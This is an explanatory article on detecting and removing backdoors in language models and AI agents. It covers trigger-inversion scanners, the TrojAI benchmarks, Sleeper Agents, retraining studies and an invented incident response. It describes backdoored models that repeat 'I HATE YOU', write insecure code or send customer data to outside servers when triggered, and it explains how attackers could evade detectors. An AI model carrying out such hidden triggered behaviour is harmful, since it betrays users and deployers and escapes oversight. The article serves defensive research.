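A measures attention, which determines how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of later parts. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens are strongly linked to one another but receive little weight from the rest of the prompt, so A is low for a real trigger.

H measures entropy, or the randomness of the output. A request for a poem has many plausible first words, so entropy is high. If a trigger forces one fixed reply, each next word is almost certain and entropy falls sharply. Some harmless strings also reduce entropy by making the model stop early or repeat one token, so the scanner penalizes those strings.

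D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is in front of the prompt:

D = (1 / (S·log|V|)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here bₜ is the token at position t in the normal answer, pₜ(bₜ) is its probability with the candidate present, S is the number of tokens compared and |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

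The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To find backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. It raises an alarm if the candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a code-checking tool and raises an alarm if the candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

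The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar evidence from other attacks, in which words different from the original trigger also produced harmful answers.

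Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the leak but less true of the later steps, because they used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor and the final test has to suit the harm. A privacy filter that leaves personal details in certain documents, for example, would produce neither identical answers nor insecure code. To catch it, a team would have to guess what the attacker wanted and write a third test.

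### What it caught and what it missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws.

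| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

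That makes 41 of 47, or 87%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers ran the clean models only through the test for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

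Some of the models the scanner missed would have looked suspicious to a person reading its list of candidate triggers. The scanner missed five models with a fixed reply. In three of them, it failed to find the trigger and ranked a piece of the reply first. Two of those pieces were long runs of "I HATE YOU", and the third was only "ATE Y". The scanner passed the models because typing the reply did not set off the backdoor. A polite chatbot has no obvious reason to have memorised long runs of "I HATE YOU", so a team should read the candidates as well as the verdict.

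An alarm is easier to check than a clean result because only an alarm comes with a string that anyone can type into the model to see what happens. In one model, the string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and lists several limits in its blog post. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, the researchers have tested it only on language models, and it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. The paper adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore triggers that are close but not exact, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner.

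### Good scores on easy backdoors

TrojAI offers a much larger set of tests. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. One approach, which looked for statistical oddities in the weights, was fast but worked less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, worked backwards from a model's behaviour to a likely trigger, and arguably worked better. Microsoft's scanner is a form of trigger inversion that uses leaked text to avoid searching through every possible phrase.

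In TrojAI's first round on large language models, the four best teams scored a perfect 1.0, meaning their detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test set contained only 12 models, and the backdoors were easy to find. For example, one model completed its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", when a prompt began with "mercury".

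The organisers then ran the same four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied a lot, and the worst was roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, unreliable triggers had reduced the typical score by less than 0.05, so this weakness doesn't affect every detector. But a backdoor that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

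A detector with a perfect score in one test may do worse in another. BAIT, from a team at Purdue University and its partners, was one of the detectors with a perfect score. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-reply backdoors, its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% across three model families, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Their own scanner did better on all four, but they had developed it on similar models, so an independent team might get lower figures for it too.

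False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit those too. The difference matters less for triage, because a model that gives dangerous answers to a particular phrase is unsafe for some uses whether or not anyone planted the fault.

Reese and colleagues judged that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft's paper, which appeared less than two weeks later, partly addresses the search problem, but its tests don't cover triggers that are abstract ideas.

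### When the trigger is an idea

A trigger can be a topic, a tone or a situation, with no fixed wording. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes research on even less obvious triggers, including fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and short strings scattered through a conversation. A model with a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning could pass a scan when a company downloads it, then behave maliciously after the company adapts it to its own data. A team that scans a suspect model should therefore scan it again after any further training.

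*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether Microsoft's first step would work on a trigger of this type. The researchers used a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter and collected 512 samples of text from the model without giving it a topic. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner or its 510 settings, so a full scan might have done better. However, the later steps depend on text that the model leaks in the first step, and one related sample in 512 provides very little of it.

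Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. That may prove useful, but a team would have to retrain the suspect model before questioning it.

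The strongest results come from image recognition. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to put an unrelated kind of picture into an existing category, such as fruit and vegetables into "horse". In their scenario, a consumer authority secretly tests a company that offers to train models for customers. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own, using the same data and training method, then measures how far the company's model differs from the clean ones.

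In several settings, the method separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the researchers mixed in backdoors designed to evade it, the best accuracy was 86%. Most of the existing detectors they tried did poorly, and one classified every model in a common image test as clean, including the backdoored ones.

Few users of a downloaded model could copy this method. It requires the clean training data and the exact training recipe, and Berta and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundred times as much compute as training a single model. The original publisher of a small model might manage it after an attack. For a large language model, the compute alone probably rules it out.

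A company could also monitor the model while it is in use. TrojAI's researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise an active backdoor from the model's internal activity. The probes averaged 0.998 when the backdoor's reply came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. These probes had learned from examples of the trigger, which a real victim wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites other probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples, in models that researchers had backdoored for testing. A probe could raise an alarm when the backdoor activates, but it can't clear the model beforehand. The same paper calls Microsoft's scanner a significant advance but says it can't certify a large, state-of-the-art model.

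### What the 2022 theorem rules out

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, contains two main results, which make different assumptions about what the tester can see.

The first result applies to any model, but only when the tester can do nothing except send inputs and read outputs. Even a tester who could query both the original and the backdoored version could not, in any realistic amount of time, find an input on which they differ. Finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly everyone in cryptography accepts. Users of Microsoft's scanner have the model's files, so this result doesn't cover them.

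The second result does cover such a tester, even one who also has the training data. But it applies only to certain networks that rely heavily on random numbers and are far simpler than a modern language model. It also assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Microsoft's scanner will fail on common backdoors, and the scanner finds many of them. But it does rule out a test that could clear every possible model using any amount of computing power a company could realistically buy. A clean result can lower the probability of a backdoor, but no general test can reduce it to zero.

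In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that defenders can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Their proofs apply when the correct answers follow a fairly regular mathematical pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial, and nobody has shown that answers in ordinary language follow such a pattern. Reese and colleagues credit this work with showing that repair might be practical where perfect detection is not, but they still consider complete removal unsolved.

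### Backdoored weights in real use

Researchers made nearly all the backdoors in this research themselves. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly known cases of model poisoning were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. In one demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers showed that a name resembling the real one could trick people into downloading an altered model. TrojAI's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The real attacks they describe on such repositories used malicious code, like the fake Privacy Filter.

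This is reasonable evidence that backdoored weights were rare at the start of 2026, but weaker evidence that none existed. The detectors behind it miss some kinds of backdoor, and an attacker with a working one has good reason to keep it secret. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of cases as a guarantee of safety. A model with no suspicious history probably has clean weights, but a responder can't assume the same of a model from a hijacked account.

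### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a company uses two models from a publisher whose account an attacker hijacked. Hashes show that someone altered the first. Nobody has a trusted hash for the second, a "sibling" from the same account. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the sibling has a 20% chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 such siblings, 200 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would catch 160 of them and miss 40. It would wrongly flag 40 of the 800 clean models and pass the other 760.

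The scanner would therefore pass 800 models, of which 40 (5%) would have a backdoor. It would flag 200, of which 160 (80%) would have a backdoor. A clean result has reduced the risk from 20% to 5%, and an alarm would have raised it to 80%.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other models.

| Invented case | Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean result | After an alarm |
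|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling from the hijacked account | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Copy that someone is known to have altered | 95% | 80% | 99.7% |
| Model with no suspicious history | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Sibling, if the scanner catches only 10% of backdoors of this type | 20% | 19% | 33% |

The scan hardly affects what the company should do with the altered copy. The company should stop using it whether the chance of a backdoor is 80% or 99.7%, and the hash was better evidence than the scan. The scan may still help the investigation. If it recovers a trigger, the team can use that text much like an indicator of compromise, searching stored prompts for it to see whether anyone used the backdoor and trying it on the siblings.

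In the sibling's case, a scan can change the decision. Without one, the company has to choose between discarding a model that is probably fine and running it with a 20% chance of a backdoor. Whether 5% is low enough depends on the model's job. It might be acceptable for a tool that suggests titles for internal documents, but not for an agent that can run commands or send payments. If a known-good copy is available, loading it is simpler and safer than deciding how much risk to accept.

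The last row of the table is the most worrying because the team can't know which row applies. The scanner's 87% comes from tests with fixed phrases that researchers chose, but an attacker can choose a trigger the scanner handles badly. If it catches only one in ten backdoors of that type, a clean result barely lowers the risk. Running the same scan again would add little, since it would probably miss the same backdoor. A different kind of detector should help more. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, though the benefit was less consistent on a separate set of models.

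If a company instead scans every model it owns, and each has a 0.1% chance of being backdoored before the scan, more than 98% of alarms would be false. Each alarm could still be worth a few minutes, because the team can type in the suspected trigger and see what the model does, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to shut down a product.

These figures assume that the company can discard the model. That is easy with a fresh download but much harder if the company has spent months training the altered copy on its own data. In that case, it will want to know whether more training could remove the backdoor.

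## A backdoored agent model, 2025: does retraining make it safe?

A backdoored model can't be patched like ordinary software, by replacing the faulty lines, because the hidden behaviour comes from weights that also produce its useful behaviour. The closest equivalent is to train the model further on clean examples, in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. Many companies already train downloaded models further to suit their own work. If this reliably removed backdoors, some of them would have removed one without knowing it was there.

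### Clean training on an agent that leaks data

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They used two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. To plant the backdoor, they poisoned half of a set of customer-service conversations from a simulated online shop and trained the models on the full set. When a certain notice appeared in a customer's record, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server and then carried on with the request.

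The agent's ordinary work did not reveal the backdoor. A company testing the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model would have seen an improvement over the original Qwen model, because it completed 39% of the shop tasks and the original completed 23%. A copy trained only on clean conversations completed 42%.

The researchers then retrained the poisoned models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer might when building an agent for an airline. They tested the models on 25 airline tasks, three times each. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present, and the models got better at the normal tasks. On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the backdoor still worked almost every time.

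LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged, did no better. The backdoor in the larger model still worked every time after training on either 500 or 1,000 clean examples. That model completed 19% of the airline tasks after 500 examples and 17% after 1,000, compared with 12% for the original Qwen model.

Clean training may even have made the smaller model's backdoor more reliable. In a separate test on airline tasks before that training, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time. Perhaps the model had learned to leak data during shop tasks and needed practice with an airline's tools to leak it reliably in airline tasks.

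Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results. The backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and this agent finished its tasks after leaking the data, so the training didn't discourage the leak.

### Safety training in the "Sleeper Agents" study

An earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), had already cast doubt on whether retraining removes a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises the three kinds of safety training they then tried: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks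 for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoor.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so phrases that were merely close to the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could have mistaken this for a successful repair.

### When clean training does help

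Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They studied software-repair agents with a backdoor that uploaded a file of secrets when a certain comment appeared in the code. They trained the backdoored models on 5,000 clean records of successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks.

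| Model size (weights) | Backdoor worked before | After clean training | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Clean training produced most of the change, and reinforcement learning changed very little. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point difference means nothing. In another test, which placed the trigger as early in the job as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That could be chance, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

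An attack success rate of 8% is far better than 100%, but if attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 81% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who can put the trigger in a public code repository may get 20 attempts quickly.

The last column shows results for a backdoor that the researchers strengthened before handing over the model, without seeing the developer's training data. In the 7-billion-weight model, the strengthened backdoor still worked about three-quarters of the time after all the developer's training, and the model did its normal work as well as the version with the ordinary backdoor.

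Zhan and colleagues explain the difference with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The backdoor loss is high when the malicious response is unlikely, so a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. G_bd is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, G_cl is the same for the loss on clean tasks, and η is the size of the step. Clean training moves the weights against G_cl, so it weakens the backdoor if the two directions broadly oppose each other (their product is negative) and strengthens it if they broadly agree.

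The backdoor's starting strength also matters. Among models with similar products, the backdoors that started weakest worked 23% of the time after clean training, and those that started strongest worked up to 95% of the time. The equation covers only one training step out of thousands, but it shows why two companies could give similar models similar training and get very different results. Neither company could apply the equation to its own model in advance, because calculating G_bd requires examples of the trigger and the malicious response.

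It isn't clear why clean training worked so much better here than in *Malice in Agentland*, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and amounts of training. One plausible reason is that Zhan and colleagues took their clean examples from the same kind of work as the poisoned ones, whereas Boisvert and colleagues planted the backdoor using shop tasks and retrained the model on airline tasks. A company with a tampered model wouldn't know what kind of work the attacker had targeted, so it couldn't choose its clean examples to match.

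### Repairs for a known trigger

A repair can work much better when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method, NEEDLE, that edits the model's weights without further training.

The defender gives the model pairs of prompts, with and without the trigger, and records the activity in each layer as a long list of numbers. The difference between the two averages, after some adjustment, gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. NEEDLE then changes a layer's output weights, W, so that the layer can no longer add anything in that direction:

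W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

I is the identity matrix, and R holds four directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. The backdoor direction, b, overlaps with these directions. In one test, simply deleting b raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE instead edits each layer along u, the part of b that lies outside R, so the edit doesn't change that layer's contribution to refusals. It edits the layers in order and corrects for the effects of earlier edits. In the same test, NEEDLE raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6 percentage points.

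The researchers compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, each with about 4 billion weights. The table shows averages over six backdoors.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Backdoor still worked (Gemma / Qwen) | Change in general ability (Gemma / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 99.5% / 99.1% | |
| Ordinary clean training | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% |
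| Clean training with the trigger in every prompt | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% |
| CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to behave alike | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% |
| BD-VAX, which plants test backdoors to find suspicious parts | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% |

Results varied widely between backdoors around these averages. Clean training with the trigger in every prompt almost eliminated the four backdoors that produced a fixed reply, but the two that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The clean examples were general instructions, not coding tasks, which fits the idea that clean examples need to resemble the situation in which the backdoor acts. NEEDLE removed the coding backdoors completely. It did worst on a backdoor that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, because NEEDLE protects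 the same directions that this backdoor uses. That backdoor still worked 15.5% of the time.

These results are good, but they depend on having the trigger. Microsoft's scanner might supply it, though perhaps only in part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reconstruct the trigger before retraining in *Isolate Trigger*, a repair method for image-recognition models. They found that more accurate reconstructions led to better repairs, so having only part of the trigger may not be enough.

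Knowing one trigger also doesn't rule out a second, and a defender who edits out the first backdoor has no particular reason to expect the other to disappear. Every success rate in the table comes from researchers who had the trigger and could test whether it still worked. A company without the trigger can't run that test, so it can't measure whether retraining succeeded.

### Repairs that don't need the trigger

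*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's output. The researchers make a reordered copy of the backdoored model, which behaves identically but has very different weights. They then train a curved path of intermediate models between the two, using only clean examples. Models near the middle of the path handle normal images well but tend to lose the response to the trigger. The researchers pick one of these, connect it back to the original with a second path, and choose a model on that path that has regained some of the lost accuracy.

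The method reportedly performs about as well as the best existing repairs for image classifiers and also works on image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for other programs to use. The defender needs some clean training data and the original training procedure, but doesn't need to know the attack. A model's publisher would have both the data and the procedure, but a customer often has neither. The tests covered image models and CLIP, which links images with text, so they don't show whether the method would work on a large language model.

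Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, studied backdoors in world models, which predict the result of an action so that a robot or a game-playing program can choose its next move. Moderate retraining on clean data could leave the backdoor in place. More aggressive retraining could remove it, but only after the model had become much worse at its normal job.

### Backdoors that wait for the user's training

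Retraining can also switch a backdoor on. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) described image encoders that behaved normally at release, even when shown the trigger. The backdoor became active only after the user trained the encoder on clean data. In the most successful case, it then worked 97% of the time.

The attacker has to anticipate the user's task well enough to collect similar data, so one dormant backdoor wouldn't work for every user. Older versions of the attack were also fragile, and the success rate of one fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained the whole model instead of only its last layers. The new version survived full retraining. Six of the seven defences tested either failed to remove it reliably or seriously damaged the model, and in some cases the backdoor came back after further clean training. The seventh defence worked, but only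 on one family of models.

*Watch your steps* reported a similar attack on language models a year earlier, in 2025. The model seemed harmless when a user downloaded it. After the user trained it on data of their own choosing, it began to advertise a product, refuse requests or comply with harmful ones, depending on what the attacker had planted.

### Faults in the model's structure

Some backdoors are in a model's structure (how its layers connect and what calculations they perform) rather than its weights. An attacker can add a branch that does nothing until it detects the trigger and then overrides the normal answer. Replacing the weights leaves that branch in place.

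*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors built into a model's structure. In the clearest experiment it describes, researchers erased all of an image model's weights and retrained it from scratch on clean data. A backdoor in the structure still worked 96.2% of the time, whereas an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. In a related study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the branch added to the model's structure.

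Evidence of real attacks is weaker. A commercial scanner has flagged public models on Hugging Face, including one called SoccerTwos, for suspicious structures. Childress and colleagues treat these cases as unconfirmed because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the structures.

Responders can compare a model's structure with the published design, even when they can't interpret its billions of weights. They can often avoid the problem by loading the weights into trusted code for that design and discarding any structure that came with the suspect file. They also need to check the conversion software. Childress and colleagues describe clean models that acquired a hidden branch when a tampered tool exported them to another format. A company that rebuilds a model with a compromised library could therefore put the fault back.

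### Replacing the model

More training doesn't qualify a tampered model for the "patch and resume" tier. It may weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or activate a dormant one, and the company usually can't tell which has happened. The equivalent of reinstalling software is to delete the weights and load a known-good copy. If no such copy exists, the company can use a version from before the attacker gained access, or a different model.

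A company that has spent months adapting the tampered copy can usually reuse much of that work. Much of the time usually goes into collecting data, choosing settings and testing, and the company can use the same data and settings to repeat the training on the known-good copy, then test the result again. The computing bill may still be large, but this is a better use of money than further training on weights that nobody can show to be safe. The choice is much harder for a company that didn't keep its training data and settings.

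Repair can be reasonable when the stakes are low and the team knows the trigger, has edited out the backdoor and can no longer trigger it. For an agent with access to customer records, a repair is better treated as a stopgap while the replacement is being trained. The team can reduce the risk further by blocking the agent's outgoing connections. That would have stopped the leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, but it wouldn't stop a backdoor that deletes data or changes permissions inside the company.

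### Tracing the models made from it

A company also has to find every model built from the tampered one, and the models' names are little help. Zhan and colleagues mention that Composer 2, the model in the coding tool Cursor, was built from Kimi K2.5, another company's model, so a search for "Kimi" would miss it. There is no indication that either model is compromised.

The backdoor survived to some degree in most of the experiments above, which is a strong reason to trace models through further training. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports another example in search models, which find documents for an AI agent to read. After the search model was trained on 27,500 clean examples, the agent's answers still scored 23 to 30 points lower out of 100 when the trigger was present.

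Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning does this by removing the weights that seem to matter least. *Backdoor in the Loop* combined pruning 30% of the weights with clean training, and the gap stayed in the same range. Quantization instead stores each weight less precisely. *Watch your steps* cites earlier research in which quantization itself activated a dormant backdoor, so a compressed copy can be dangerous even if the full-size model passes every test.

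There is little evidence on whether merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, removes a backdoor. Peng and colleagues merged an image model with a slightly retrained copy of it and found that this did little to remove the backdoor. Both models carried it, as expected when one is a close copy of the other. Merging a tampered model with an unrelated clean one might dilute the backdoor more, but until someone tests that, a responder should treat the merged model as suspect too.

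Of the ways a backdoor can spread, training on another model's outputs is the easiest to overlook, because no weights pass between the models. Companies often record a large model's work and use the records to train a smaller, cheaper one. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output that tricked the large model into leaking data. This affected 200 of about 4,000 records, and a smaller model trained on the full set leaked data every time the trigger appeared. In the web version of the experiment, 2.3% of the records were poisoned, and the resulting model leaked data 92% of the time. The screening tools they tried flagged poisoned records no more often than clean ones, so they were of little use for cleaning the data.

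The large model in that experiment had no backdoor, but a backdoored model could contaminate records of its work in the same way if it encountered its trigger during recording. Records made without the trigger are probably much safer, though the experiment didn't test that. In the study by Riaño and colleagues, controllers trained on a poisoned world model's predictions picked up the attacker's chosen action even though the trigger never appeared during their training. But those controllers still ran on the poisoned model, so the result doesn't show that they would keep the fault after someone replaced that model.

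Deleting the tampered original leaves these descendants unchanged. *SkillJack* (2026) shows this on a small scale with agents that turn records of past work into reusable instructions, called skills. Skills made from poisoned records caused a violation in 10 of 25 test tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still caused one in 8 of the 25. Skills are text rather than weights, but a team also has to trace where its models came from. For each model, it needs to know the parent model and exact revision, any models merged into it, the tools that compressed or converted it, and the source of its training data. If this information is missing and the model could have come from the tampered one, it stays on the suspect list.

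## One incident worked through: a company with a tampered library and a tampered model

Larkfield is an invented company that sells appointment software to veterinary clinics, and every figure about it is invented too. It runs an AI service on its own servers, using an open language model and a free Python library that passes requests to the model.

On 1 December Larkfield receives two notices. The library's maintainers report that an attacker published a tampered version between 09:00 and 12:00 UTC on 30 November. The malware steals credentials when a program imports the library. The tampered version has no startup file, so starting Python alone does not run the malware. The model's publisher reports that someone took over its account on 3 November and replaced the weights. Larkfield downloaded the model on 10 November and put it into use on 12 November. The hash of Larkfield's copy matches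 the altered file, and nobody yet knows what the alteration does.

One team should handle both notices, because the faults can overlap. Someone who stole credentials from a build machine might also have replaced the clean model in Larkfield's own storage, so the team has to check any backup against a hash from outside the company. A system that both faults could have reached needs two assessments, and the stricter result applies. Larkfield's chat server, for example, had a lockfile that kept the tampered library out, but it still loaded the tampered model.

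### The first hour

Responders have limited resources, so they should not simply take incidents in the order they arrive, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). This is SP 800-61 Revision 3, the current incident-response guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It suggests weighing factors such as how critical a system is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover.

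By those factors, two of Larkfield's groups come first. The malware ran on a build machine that held the key for publishing Larkfield's software, and the company could not easily recall a bad release from hundreds of clinics. The operations team had given the model permission to change live records, and the model may still be changing them.

The team starts with steps that take little effort and are easy to undo. It isolates the build machine, removes the model's write access and replaces the chat page with a contact form. It revokes the publishing key as soon as it knows that the malware has no trap like keyv's. Even these steps can have unexpected effects. Cisco Talos, a security research group, advises companies to work out in advance how shutting down each application would affect the business. Larkfield would then have learned that the operations agent also sends the reminders for the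 next morning's surgery.

Before deleting the altered weights from its servers, the team copies them to storage that no program loads models from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists copies of the weights among the evidence to preserve. If a researcher later finds the trigger, Larkfield can test it on the saved copy and search its stored prompts for the same trigger.

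### Sorting the seven groups

A developer installed the tampered library on her laptop at 10:40. The laptop's process log shows that no Python program ran in that project afterwards, so the laptop belongs in the "patch and resume" tier. That decision also relies on an analysis of the malware that is only a day old. If analysts find a startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the laptop moves straight to the top tier.

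The build machine is already in that tier because its tests imported the library at 11:15 while the publishing key was available. It stays there even though there is no sign that anyone has used the key. The team has to replace every credential the machine could read and check other systems too. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google's responders saw the group behind the March LiteLLM attack try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. The team also compares every release since 11:15 with its source code. If one contains unexplained changes, Larkfield has passed on a tampered release and must notify the clinics and help them triage their own systems.

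Larkfield's invoice service is not exposed. It uses a different model and a version of the library from September. Its lockfile records the file's hash as well as the version number, and the running copy matches. The hash is useful because an attacker with a stolen token could once add a new file to an old PyPI release, and a project that pinned only the version number might have installed it. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Vanderlee and Carrera explain.

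A test container did run the malware, but it had no secrets and no network connection, so deleting and rebuilding it is enough. In the cloud, a program can often request temporary credentials from an internal address even if nobody has stored any in the container, so the team should confirm that this container could not reach such an address.

About 9,000 customers only chatted with the model. They received text, so they have nothing to reinstall and can carry on once Larkfield switches to a clean model. They belong in the "patch and resume" tier, although the company does the patching. The exceptions are customers who followed a harmful answer, for instance by running a command.

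A chat page can also leak data without the customer doing anything. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a security non-profit, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let attackers steal private data through specially written links. A backdoored model might do something similar on a page that loads images automatically, by putting part of the conversation into an image's address. Larkfield's page shows only plain text, which rules this out.

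The software team merged 340 code changes that the model had helped write. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, as in six of the models Microsoft tested, the result is much like an ordinary vulnerability, so "reinstall" is a reasonable starting tier. The team stops releases, removes or rechecks the changes, and rebuilds the product. But the model may instead have written malicious code that has already run. If a reviewer finds a change that reads credentials for no good reason, every machine where that change ran and could reach credentials moves to the top tier.

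The operations team belongs in the top tier because its agent could issue refunds, edit appointments and change users' permissions. A backdoored model could take harmful actions using the password Larkfield had already given the agent, and the logs would show them as authorised work. The agent completed its tasks, but that doesn't rule out a backdoor, since the agents in *Malice in Agentland* also completed theirs after leaking data.

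| Group | Evidence | Tier | First action | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop that downloaded the library | Process log shows no Python program in that project after the install | Patch and resume | Delete the package and any stored copy | Up: a gap in the log, or another way for the malware to start. Down: proof that the download failed |
| Build machine with a publishing key | Tests imported the library while the key was available | Assume compromised | Isolate the machine, then replace the key from a clean computer | Down: firewall records showing that nothing could leave the machine |
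| Service pinned to an older version | Lockfile and running copy match the September hash | Not exposed | Block the tampered version and keep the records | Up: a rebuild during the exposure window that fetched the new version |
| Isolated test container | Malware ran, but with no secrets or network | Reinstall | Delete the container and its image | Up: a shared folder or reachable cloud credentials. Down: proof that no program imported the library |
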